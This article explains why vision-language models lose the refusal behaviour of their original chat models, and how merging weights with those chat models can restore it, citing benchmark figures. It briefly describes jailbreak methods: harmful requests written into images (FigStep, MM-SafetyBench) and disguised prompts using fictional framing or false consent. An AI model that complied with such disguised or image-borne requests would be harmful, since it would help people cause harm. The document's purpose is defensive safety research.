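# Restoring refusal in vision-language models by merging them with the original chat model

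## What does a chat model lose when it learns to read images?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and replies in text. A user can give it a photograph of a road sign and ask for a translation, or a chart and ask which year had the highest sales. Developers usually start with a chat model that already follows instructions and declines harmful requests, connect it to a component that processes images, and train the combination on pictures paired with text. The resulting VLM often answers harmful requests that the chat model refused, even when the request is plain text with no picture. One repair takes little compute and needs only the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It mixes the VLM's language weights with those of the original chat model.

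### Three parts, two stages of training

A VLM typically consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a pretrained language model (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, 2024). LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023 whose recipe many later teams copied, has this structure. Its vision encoder, an existing image network called CLIP, turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors, Z. The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so the projector converts them. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, the projector is a single trainable matrix W, and its output is H = W·Z. The vectors in H have the same length as the language model's word vectors, so the model can process a picture as a run of extra tokens, the units in which it reads text.

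LLaVA-1.5, the next version, uses a small two-layer network as its projector. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes how the model joins the image tokens to the tokens of the user's instruction and passes the sequence to the language model, which writes the reply one token at a time. This language model, the VLM's language backbone, began as Vicuna 1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. Vicuna 1.5 is therefore LLaVA-1.5's original chat model.

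Training has two stages, which the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes for LLaVA. In the first, developers freeze the vision encoder and the language model and train only the projector, on captioned images. In the second, visual instruction tuning, they keep the encoder frozen and train the projector and the language model together on conversations about images, using about 665,000 samples for LLaVA-1.5. *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) treats this sequence as standard, and the experiments in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) follow LLaVA in freezing the encoder and updating the language component.

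Some vision-language models are trained without changing the language model's original weights. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) points out that MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connecting layer, and that CogVLM's developers added new visual modules inside each layer of the language model and trained those instead. In models of the LLaVA type, however, the second stage of training changes the original weights, which are where the chat model's refusals come from.

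### How refusal gets into a chat model, and how researchers measure it

Chat models learn to refuse through training. According to *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), developers usually pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then apply instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies. The resulting model declines certain requests, typically with an apology and a statement that it cannot help.

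The training set for teaching refusal in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) holds 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies. It pairs harmful requests, some blunt and some disguised, with refusals. It also pairs harmless requests that look suspicious with helpful answers, because a model trained only on the harmful half starts to refuse harmless requests too. The researchers first trained a Llama 2 7B model on 300,000 general examples from which they had removed the refusals, and it complied with 59.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test. When they added 200,000 of the safety examples to the mixture, the resulting model complied with 3.1%, and its scores for general ability hardly differed. Since a few hours of training on examples can teach a model to refuse, it is less surprising that a few hours of training on other examples can undo this.

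The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Lower is safer. Some studies report a safety score instead, which is one minus the ASR. Either number depends heavily on who or what judges the replies:

- Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases.
- Xie and colleagues look for substantial content that helps with the request. A reply that opens with an apology and then complies is a failure under this rule, and a reply that cheerfully agrees but delivers nothing is a refusal.
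- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, passed each request and reply to LLaMA-Guard 3 8B, a model specialised in classifying harmful content, and counted the replies that it marked as unsafe.

The same behaviour may therefore produce an attack success rate of 50% in one study and 30% in another. Comparisons within one study that uses a single judge are much more reliable.

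### What the tests contain

Two common safety tests use only text. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, phrased as direct commands. WildJailbreak, the evaluation set that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, is harder because its 2,000 harmful requests are disguised. Each prompt combines several tricks that real users had tried on chatbots, such as fictional framings or false claims of consent.

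Three others add a picture, and they differ in where they put the harmful content. For *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios and made three images for each, giving 5,040 question-image pairs. They moved the phrase that revealed the harm from the question into the image, as a generated picture, written words, or both. In the illegal activity scenario, LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR was 5.3% for the plain text question and 79.4% when the phrase appeared as writing in the image.

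Some MM-SafetyBench scenarios don't test refusal in the ordinary sense, though. They consist of requests for legal, financial or health advice, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered between 79% and 92% of these even when they were given as plain text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) bases its main results on eight of the 13 scenarios because text-only language models also did poorly on the other five. If the original chat model already answered questions about investments, the VLM's answers to them don't show a loss of refusal, so a high overall ASR on this benchmark overstates the damage from visual training.

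FigStep uses typographic images, which contain the whole request as written text, and pairs them with a neutral text prompt. Its 500 questions cover ten forbidden topics, and Gong and colleagues measured an average ASR of 82.5% on six open VLMs. In SIUO, named after the paper *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), the image and the text are each harmless, but the combination is dangerous. One example pairs a view down from a rooftop with a request for encouragement to explore new worlds. The test has 167 cases written by people and 102 written with AI assistance, in nine domains. A VLM can fail here because it did not work out what the two inputs mean together, even if its habit of refusing is intact. GPT-4V, the best of 15 models in the original evaluation, gave a safe reply in only 53% of cases.

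Researchers mostly use three tests with fixed answers to check that a repaired VLM can still interpret images. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) has 3,217 multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities, from locating objects to social reasoning. The model gets each question several times with the options rotated and must be right every time, so a pure guesser would pass a four-option question about once in 256 attempts. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has yes-or-no questions in 14 subtasks, ten on perception and four on reasoning. Guessing succeeds more often here, since half the answers are yes. *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest, with about 19,000 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories, nine on still images and three on video. Researchers were still using MMBench and MME in 2026, for example in *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention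 Collapse* (2026).

### The size of the loss

Lee and colleagues measured this loss most directly. They applied the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe to LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, which Meta had trained extensively for safety. They first removed every item from the LLaVA data that LLaMA-Guard 3 flagged for unsafe text or a separate detector flagged for unsafe images. Any loss of refusal would then be hard to blame on harmful examples in the training set.

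| Test | ASR of LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | ASR after visual training |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (text) | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak (text) | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Text average | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench (image) | – | 96.4% |
| SIUO (image) | – | 96.0% |
| FigStep (image) | – | 97.6% |
| Image average | – | 96.2% |

On text, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. These averages correspond to weighting WildJailbreak nearly eight times as heavily as SORRY-Bench, so they mostly reflect disguised requests. The ASR rose less for direct commands, though it still quadrupled.

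The 96.2% figure for images is a failure rate, not a measured loss, because LLaMA-2 Chat cannot take images and so there is no earlier value to compare it with. The figure also depends on the judge. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Lee and colleagues found an average of 97.3% over the three image tests, whereas Liu and colleagues, who graded with the help of GPT-4, had reported about 72% on MM-SafetyBench with their most effective images.

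Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the procedure with Vicuna 1.5 7B, with text ASR rising from 11.6% to 58.7%. Other language skills did not decline overall. On seven tests of knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and multilingual ability, LLaMA-2 Chat averaged 51.4% both before and after visual training. Zong and colleagues, however, found that the LLaVA-1.5 models scored five to seven points below their original chat models on a combined measure of language helpfulness. Refusal may be the most fragile of the backbone's abilities, but not the only one that visual training weakens.

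Zong and colleagues also independently checked the safety result on other models and tests. On a set of 500 blunt harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat had an ASR of zero, while MiniGPT-v2, a VLM built on it, had 19%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored only slightly higher on that set than its original chat model, 6.5% compared with 3.3%, but on the unsafe questions of another test the rise was larger, from 9.5% to 26.5%. The team searched LLaVA's training data and found 247 samples that a safety classifier marked as harmful. Retraining without them lowered the 26.5% to 22.5%, still more than twice the original chat model's rate. Harmful training data thus accounts for part of the loss, and visual training on harmless data accounts for much of the rest. The VLMs had become more willing to accept instructions of every kind, and they also refused fewer harmless questions that only sound dangerous.

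All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Many VLMs from 2025 and 2026 refuse far more, so the figures describe what the plain LLaVA recipe does to a chat model, not how current systems typically behave.

### The idea of the repair

The obvious remedy is further training on safety examples. This takes fairly little computing time for a model of this size. Lee and colleagues needed about one hour on four H100 processors for supervised safety training, and about 18 hours for a preference-based method. But the training requires a suitable dataset of images, harmful requests and good refusals, and it can make the model refuse too often or interpret images less accurately.

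Merging requires no new data or training. Visual instruction tuning changes the backbone's weights but not its structure, so each weight has a counterpart at the same position in the original chat model, which still refuses harmful requests. A developer can compare the two values and move each weight part of the way back to its original value. The aim is to restore refusal without losing much of the visual skill, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this.

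The chat model has no encoder or projector, so merging leaves those parts unchanged. The projector and the backbone adapted to each other during the second stage, so the further merging moves the backbone back toward the chat model, the less it may suit the projector. Merging has no effect on MiniGPT-4, because training never changed its backbone.

If a developer fully restores the language backbone's original chat weights, the model processes text-only requests exactly as the original chat model did, and for LLaMA-2 Chat the text ASR returns to 10.4%. But images still pass through the projector into those language weights, which were never trained to refuse anything presented as an image.

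## How are the weights of the two models combined?

The simplest merge is interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the two models' values for each parameter. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), under the name WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). They started from CLIP, which LLaVA uses as its vision encoder. CLIP can classify a picture without special training by finding which of several candidate captions fits it best.

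Further training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 86.2%. Its average accuracy on five related test sets, which include sketches, paintings and unusual photographs, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. An equal average of the weights from before and after this training scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other five sets, in both cases more than either of the models it was made from.

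### Interpolation, step by step

For a VLM and its original chat model, the same average is

merged = (1 − λ) · VLM + λ · original

where λ is the merge share, the weight given to the original model. At λ = 0 the backbone stays as it is, and at λ = 1 it has its original weights again.

Suppose a backbone had only three weights instead of billions. Their original values are (0.40, −0.10, 0.25), and visual instruction tuning changes them to (0.52, −0.12, 0.05). With λ = 0.5, the first merged weight is 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.46. The same calculation for the other two gives −0.11 and 0.15.

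There is another way to write this. The visual task vector is the difference between the VLM's weights and the original ones, in this case (0.12, −0.02, −0.20). Since the VLM equals the original plus this vector, the formula becomes

merged = original + (1 − λ) · (VLM − original)

With λ = 0.5, the developer adds half of each change to the original weights and again gets (0.46, −0.11, 0.15). Interpolation therefore keeps the same fraction of every change that visual training made, whether the change helps the model interpret images or weakens refusal.

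The second formula is convenient when a developer trained the VLM with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). This method freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The fine-tuned matrix is W + s·B·A, where s is a fixed scale, so its task vector is s·B·A. Interpolating with the original model multiplies the adapter's contribution by 1 − λ, which gives W + (1 − λ)·s·B·A.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) trained adapters of this kind in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned aligned text models for tasks such as coding and medical advice, then interpolated each fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. Their settings give s = 2, so merging with λ = 0.5 is equivalent to using the same adapter with s = 1. A developer who keeps the adapter as a separate file can change λ each time the model loads.

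### Why averaging doesn't ruin the model

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one. The average of two networks trained separately from random starting weights typically does no better than guessing. One reason is that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a layer with n units has n! orderings that all compute the same function. Unit 12 in one network may compute the same feature as unit 300 in the other, in which case averaging the two networks mixes unrelated features. A VLM's backbone starts from the chat model's weights and tends to keep its units in the same roles, which avoids this problem.

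The other part of the explanation concerns the loss, which measures how badly a model does on some data. Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, meaning that it never exceeds the loss of the worse endpoint by more than a small tolerance ε. Models that share a starting point usually meet this condition, and researchers describe them as lying in the same low-loss region, or basin.

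For two models A and B, Song and Zheng also give a bound on the loss at the midpoint:

loss(midpoint) − ½ · [loss(A) + loss(B)] ≤ (K/8) · ‖A − B‖²

K limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. The bound grows with the square of this distance, so it is four times as loose for a model that has moved twice as far from its original.

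This gives only limited reassurance that merging can repair refusal. The original chat model does very badly on image tasks because it never learned to use the projector's output, and the VLM does badly on harmful requests. Even if no model on the path between them does much worse than the worse endpoint on either task, some models on the path could be poor at both.

Restoring refusal by merging needs a stronger pattern, which Wortsman and colleagues observed in image classifiers. On ImageNet and the five related sets, the merged model's accuracy was at least the average of its two parents' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions as the merge, for every mixture. Experiments are needed to show whether refusal and visual skill follow the same pattern.

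### Task arithmetic and safety vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, generalised the second formula. They compute a task vector τ by subtracting a model's weights before some training from its weights afterwards, and then add it to a model with the same architecture:

new = model + s · τ

Adding s times the visual task vector τ to the original chat model's weights is the same as interpolating with λ = 1 − s when s is between 0 and 1. Values of s outside this range give weights beyond the two endpoints. In the example, s = −0.5 gives (0.34, −0.09, 0.35), which is past the original model on the side away from the VLM.

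Ilharco and colleagues used negative values to remove unwanted behaviour. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early text model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

Task vectors from different kinds of training can also go into the same model. A safety vector is the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of an unaligned version of it. Farn and colleagues describe two ways in which earlier teams obtained the unaligned version: some fine-tuned the aligned model on harmful data, and one used a checkpoint from before alignment. The developer then computes

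repaired = VLM + β · (aligned − unaligned)

where β sets the strength.

Suppose the original chat model in the example has an unaligned version with weights (0.38, −0.16, 0.27). The safety vector is then (0.02, 0.06, −0.02), and adding it to the VLM with β = 1 gives (0.54, −0.06, 0.03). Interpolation cannot produce this result because it keeps the second weight between −0.12 and −0.10. The first weight also moves further from its original value of 0.40.

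Interpolation therefore undoes part of the visual training, while adding a safety vector keeps the whole visual task vector and adds another change, which may interfere with it. The two operations are the same if the developer uses the VLM itself as the unaligned model. The safety vector is then the original model's weights minus the VLM's, and adding it with strength β is interpolation with λ = β.

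Some evidence from outside safety suggests that a VLM can absorb a change learned from text alone. In *VFA*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned text models on 100,000 multilingual examples and merged the resulting changes into five VLMs built on the same text models. They chose averaging, task arithmetic or TIES for each VLM. All five VLMs' average scores on six multilingual image tests rose, by 0.6 to 10.6 points. When they instead trained the VLMs directly on the same kind of text, the average fell for four of the five.

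### TIES: trim, choose a sign, merge

Researchers designed several other schemes for combining many fine-tuned models into one. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two ways in which task vectors interfere with each other. Many entries are small changes that hardly affect performance but dilute the important ones, and two models may have moved the same weight in opposite directions. Their method has three steps:

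1. Trim each task vector. Keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. Choose a sign for each weight. Add up the trimmed entries for that weight across all models and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge. Average only the nonzero entries that have the chosen sign, multiply the result by a scale, and add it to the starting weights.

If a weight changed by +0.12 in one model and −0.04 in another, the total is positive, so TIES uses +0.12, whereas a plain average would use +0.04. By default, TIES keeps the top 20% of changes and uses a scale of 1. Yadav and colleagues found that models that kept only these changes did about as well on eleven tasks as models that kept all of them.

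When a developer merges a VLM with its own original, there is only one task vector, so signs can't conflict and trimming is the only step that makes a difference. Its effect depends on which model is the base, the model to which the developer adds the trimmed vector, because a weight whose entry is trimmed keeps its value from the base. In the example, the second weight changed by only 0.02, so its entry is removed if the developer keeps the two largest of the three. With λ = 0.5, the result is (0.46, −0.12, 0.15) if the VLM is the base and (0.46, −0.10, 0.15) if the original is. Plain interpolation gave −0.11 for the second weight.

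Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, used TIES in this way, with the VLM as the base. They merged LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with the Mistral text model it came from, and two other LLaVA models with Vicuna 1.5. They wanted to recover reasoning in text and did not test refusal. They chose trimming because they expected the largest differences to be in weights that had mattered for language and that visual training had damaged. This is a guess, and it could be wrong for refusal, because the largest differences might just as well be the ones the model needs for images. Trimming would then undo the most useful part of visual training and keep the rest.

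### DARE, SLERP and separate shares for each layer

DARE (drop and rescale) sets each entry of the task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*). Averaged over many random draws, each entry keeps its value, because (1 − p) · change / (1 − p) = change. The expected output of a single linear layer also stays the same, because that output is a sum of weights times inputs. This argument covers only the average over draws for one layer, but a developer uses a single draw in a network with many nonlinear layers, so the method also needs support from experiments.

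In those experiments, the researchers could drop 90% of the changes in fine-tuned text models with little effect, and even more in larger models. Ordinary fine-tuning had mostly changed weights by less than 0.002, far less than the invented numbers in the worked example. But after continued pretraining on large amounts of text, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working. A developer can check the size of the visual task vector before trying DARE.

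Suppose p = 0.5 and DARE happens to remove the first entry of the example's task vector. It then doubles the other two, giving (0, −0.04, −0.40). With λ = 0.5 the developer adds half of this to the original and gets (0.40, −0.12, 0.05). The first weight is back at its original value, and the other two have the VLM's values. Whenever p equals λ, each merged weight takes either the original's value or the VLM's, at random. If p is larger than λ, the weights whose entries were kept overshoot the VLM's values. With p = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, they move five times as far from the original as visual training moved them. Yu and colleagues proposed DARE to reduce interference among several task vectors. Merging a single VLM with its original involves only one task vector, so there is less reason to use DARE.

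SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors,

merged = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · VLM + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · original

Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than their average length, and SLERP corrects for this. In the example, the vectors are about 26 degrees apart, and SLERP with λ = 0.5 gives (0.472, −0.113, 0.154), which has the same direction as the plain average but is 2.6% longer. The angle between the weights of a lightly fine-tuned model and those of its original is usually much smaller, so SLERP and plain averaging give almost the same weights.

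Finally, a developer can choose a separate merge share for each layer ℓ:

merged(ℓ) = (1 − λ(ℓ)) · VLM(ℓ) + λ(ℓ) · original(ℓ)

If the three example weights belonged to three layers with shares of 0, 0.5 and 1, the result would be (0.52, −0.11, 0.25). *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) applies the same idea to task vectors in text models. It ranks the layers and reduces their coefficients down the ranking, linearly for one model and logarithmically for another. It also combines this weighting with TIES and DARE. Giving each layer its own share would help most if refusal and visual skill depended on different layers.

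Varying the shares by layer or trimming usually takes the merged model off the straight line between its parents. Each weight still lies between its two parent values as long as the shares stay between 0 and 1. Adding a safety vector can move weights outside that range.

### Carrying out a merge

Many of these studies use MergeKit, an open toolkit introduced in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024). It can run on an ordinary processor with limited memory. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the user writes a short recipe that lists the models and a merge method, and the program then loads the models, matches their tensors (blocks of weights) by name and applies the method.

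The tensor names often don't match, because a VLM's file may store the backbone under a longer name that marks it as the language part. To handle the difference in structure, Ratzlaff and colleagues extracted the language weights from the VLM, merged them as if they were an ordinary text model, and then reattached the vision encoder. The developer should also check that each matched pair of tensors has the same shape. MergeKit doesn't merge configuration files, so the repaired model needs the VLM's configuration, tokenizer and image-processing settings.

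The encoder and projector come from the VLM unchanged. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, where they merged Llama-3.2-11B-Vision with a text reward model, which scores replies instead of writing them. They combined only the parts that both models had. They did not measure refusal, but for most merge methods and tests, the merged model judged replies better with the image than without it, so the backbone could still use the encoder's output.

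The vocabulary needs separate treatment. A language model has an embedding table with one row of weights per token, and an output layer with a matching row for each token it can produce. Developers may add tokens when they build a VLM, such as a placeholder for the image, and the new rows have no counterpart in the original chat model. *Dynin-Omni* (2026) compares three solutions for a similar case, a text-and-image model that gained speech tokens. All of them take the new rows from the newly trained model, which in a repair would be the VLM. They differ in the rows that both models share:

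- One interpolates the shared rows like all other weights.
- One takes them from the newly trained model.
- One takes them from the earlier model, and this is the option that *Dynin-Omni* adopts.

Taking the shared rows from the VLM carries the least risk to visual ability, while taking them from the chat model restores the exact word vectors that its later layers were trained with. A developer would have to test which choice is better for refusal.

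The remaining decision is the value of λ. Wortsman and colleagues recommend an equal average when nothing else is known, but they base this on image classifiers. Trying another value requires a new evaluation but no training. Farn and colleagues tried shares from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and picked the one that did best on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task. They therefore did not consider safety when choosing the share, although safety was the purpose of the merge. Li, Lin and colleagues chose their settings on 400 held-out examples and found that the best values varied by test.

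A developer repairing a VLM needs at least two held-out sets to choose λ, one of harmful requests and one of ordinary visual questions. Text refusal alone would tend to favour values near 1, and visual accuracy alone values near 0. The harmful requests should include images as well as plain text, and a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous would reveal over-refusal. The developer can fix the largest acceptable loss of visual accuracy in advance, then take the λ with the lowest attack success rate within that limit. The final scores should come from separate test questions, because the developer has already used the held-out ones to choose λ.

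The two endpoints are also worth testing. At λ = 0 the merged model should behave exactly like the VLM, and at λ = 1 plain interpolation should give the original chat model's answers to text. A failure at either end suggests mismatched names, wrongly handled vocabulary rows or a reversed coefficient.

### Converting coefficients between papers

The coefficient is easy to reverse by mistake because papers define it in opposite ways. Wortsman and colleagues use α for the weight of the fine-tuned model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applies WiSE-FT to text models that solve mathematics problems, uses δ for the weight of the earlier model. A value of 0.9 therefore gives the later model 90% of the weight in the first paper but 10% in the second.

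Ratzlaff and colleagues' notation is especially confusing because their printed formula doesn't match what they did. The formula adds α times (VLM − original) to the VLM, which would push the model away from the original. In the example, α = 0.5 without trimming would give (0.58, −0.13, −0.05). Their appendix and results show that they instead moved the VLM toward the original, with α as the original's weight. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored 59.7% before merging and 66.0% with α = 0.95, the same score as the original Mistral model.

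| Work | Symbol | What it multiplies | Equivalent merge share λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | α | fine-tuned model | 1 − α |
| *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* | δ | earlier model | δ |
| Farn and colleagues | λ | fine-tuned model | 1 − their λ |
| Ratzlaff and colleagues | α | original minus VLM, after trimming | α for weights that survive trimming, 0 for the others |
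| Ilharco and colleagues | λ | task vector | 1 − their λ, for one vector added to the original |
| Yadav and colleagues | λ | merged task vector | with one vector: 1 − their λ for weights that survive trimming, 1 for the others |
| Li, Lin and colleagues, averaging | λ | VLM | none; the reward model's share is 1 − their λ |
| Li, Shi and colleagues, averaging | α | VLM | none; the multilingual model's share is 1 − α |

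The last two have no equivalent because the partner is not the VLM's original model. The strength β of a safety vector generally can't be converted either. Doubling β doubles the added change, but it doesn't bring the VLM a known fraction of the way back to the original chat model.

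## How much refusal comes back when a model is interpolated toward its original?

In text models, interpolation can bring back most of the refusal that fine-tuning removed. In the closest test on VLMs, it brought back less, and it had no effect on how often one of the two models refused harmful requests written into images.

### The precedent in text models

Farn and colleagues ran their interpolation experiments on three aligned models and four harmless tasks (reasoning, medical advice, writing code and calling software tools), with three random seeds for each combination. They sent the models plainly worded harmful requests from two sets, AdvBench (520 requests) and HEx-PHI (330 requests in 11 categories), and used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to judge the replies.

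The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI, averaged over the seeds. Each pair lists the fine-tuned model first and the merged model second.

| Fine-tuning task | LLaMA-3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 1.2% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | 12.4% → 6.4% | 0.5% → 0.0% | 17.9% → 12.3% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% → 4.1% | 1.9% → 1.2% | 12.4% → 11.1% |
| Code | 11.7% → 4.3% | 5.8% → 3.0% | 8.0% → 7.9% |
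| Tool use | 3.5% → 2.4% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 8.1% → 9.4% |

Merging helped most with LLaMA-3 fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. It undid 92% of the rise in ASR on HEx-PHI and lowered the ASR on AdvBench from 30.1% to 0.3%. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining fine-tuning, left the same model's ASR above 31% on HEx-PHI. Merging also slightly improved task performance over the fine-tuned model in nine of the twelve combinations, and in the other three it lowered the score by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

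In other cases, merging undid only part of the rise in ASR on HEx-PHI, about half for LLaMA-3 trained on reasoning and about two fifths for Qwen2.5 trained on medical advice. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 for code or tool use had not made it less safe on HEx-PHI. Tool-use training lowered its ASR below the original aligned model's, and merging raised it again because a merge moves the model toward the original's behavior, including its failures.

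The gains also differed by type of harm. After training on reasoning or medical advice, both LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 gave many harmful replies about fraud and political campaigning. Merging reduced harmful replies in most categories, but some did not improve. Model size made less difference. Merging lowered the average ASR in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion.

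How much refusal comes back depends heavily on the merge share. When Farn and colleagues plotted task performance against attack success rate (ASR) for shares from 0.1 to 0.9, the merged models lay along smooth curves, so a developer can trade one against the other in small steps. But they chose the final share by task performance alone, which can leave much of the refusal unrecovered. For LLaMA-3 trained on medical advice, plain interpolation gave an ASR of 4.1% on HEx-PHI, while SLERP gave 24.3% and DARE 23.4%. At equal shares, SLERP and plain interpolation give almost the same weights, so the gap between them probably arose because the selection rule allowed a different share for each method. The SLERP model scored 0.579 on the medical task and the plain merge 0.574, so selecting by this score alone would favor the SLERP model even though it is much less safe.

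Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to VLMs. Farn and colleagues tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks, whereas visual training raised LLaMA-2 Chat's ASR most on disguised requests. They also fine-tuned the models in the table on at most 4,000 examples (500 steps of eight examples each), whereas LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning used about 665,000. Longer training usually moves the weights further from the original, which makes a good merge less certain.

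### Two medical VLMs and their originals

Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *The Forgotten Shield*, tried the same method on two medical VLMs, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They called it ModelMerge and used it as a baseline for their own method, which adds an orthogonalised safety vector.

Lingshu-7B is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is already a VLM. Merging Lingshu with its original moves it toward that earlier VLM, so the merge can restore only the refusal lost in medical training. This training was extensive, as the instruction-tuning data listed in *Lingshu* (2025) total about five million examples.

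HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B is closer to the LLaVA case. According to FreedomIntelligence's model card for *HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B*, it was built from Qwen2-7B, a text model, and uses the LLaVA-1.5 architecture. Its training data included PubMedVision, a collection of 1.3 million questions and answers about medical images. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) built PubMedVision from research papers with the help of GPT-4V, as they describe in *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale*.

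Merging HuatuoGPT-Vision with Qwen2-7B would be close to repairing a VLM with its original chat model, but Zhao and colleagues do not name the partner they used. The merged model's scores on two Chinese medical exams rose from 73.5% to 84.0% and from 69.8% to 79.3%, which would make sense if the partner was a text model with better Chinese medical knowledge than the VLM. Even then, the partner may not have been a chat model. The card gives the backbone's name without "Instruct", the suffix Qwen uses for its chat models, so the backbone may have started as a pretrained model with little tendency to refuse.

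Zhao and colleagues also don't report the merge share or safety scores for either original model. If they chose the share by task performance, as Farn and colleagues did, they didn't take refusal into account, and a larger share of the original model might have restored more of it.

### Text improves more than images

Zhao and colleagues used seven sets of safety tests and ran four of them both as plain text and as FigStep typographic images. Of these four, HarmBench, CATQA and HEx-PHI are general, while MedSafetyBench contains requests that violate medical ethics, such as persuading a patient to join a trial by hiding its risks. They used two language models as judges, Qwen3Guard for the general requests and DeepSeek-V3 for the medical ones. All results are safety scores, so higher is safer.

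On plain text, merging raised Lingshu's score from 0.475 to 0.610 on HarmBench and from 0.700 to 0.915 on CATQA. When the same requests were written in an image, the score rose from 0.238 to 0.258 on HarmBench and from 0.213 to 0.220 on CATQA. HarmBench has 400 requests, so a gain of 0.020 is eight more safe replies, which could easily be chance.

The first two rows of the next table show averages over all four sets. The last three use only HarmBench and MedSafetyBench, because some entries for the other two sets look wrong.

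| Average safety score | Lingshu-7B | Lingshu-7B merged | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, four sets | 0.611 | 0.755 | 0.325 | 0.531 |
| FigStep, four sets | 0.262 | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| Text, two sets | 0.539 | 0.665 | 0.388 | 0.458 |
| FigStep, two sets | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.386 |
| Other image attacks, two sets | 0.555 | 0.569 | 0.362 | 0.362 |

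Over the four sets, both models improved much more on text than on FigStep images. Lingshu's average on images even fell slightly. The improvement on text was still modest. Lingshu's average ASR on text fell from 38.9% to 24.5%, a little over a third, whereas merging removed about nine tenths of the harmful replies in Farn and colleagues' best case.

Some of HuatuoGPT-Vision's numbers are hard to believe, however. Its safety score on CATQA before merging is 0.000, which would mean that it gave a harmful answer to every plain-text request. Yet it scored 0.124 when the same requests came as images, which is usually the more effective attack, and 0.523 on the plain text of HEx-PHI. A failed run or a missing value seems more likely. The rise in the CATQA score to 0.593 after merging accounts for almost three quarters of the model's average gain on text.

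The merged models' FigStep scores on HEx-PHI are also suspect. The other HEx-PHI results for the original and merged models correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 300, but these two, 0.2164 and 0.1673, do not. They fit 119 and 92 replies out of 550, and 550 is the size of CATQA. Zhao and colleagues may have entered results from the wrong test. (HuatuoGPT-Vision's merged FigStep score on HarmBench, 0.3135, is not a whole number of replies out of 400 either, but it may just be a misprint for 0.3125.)

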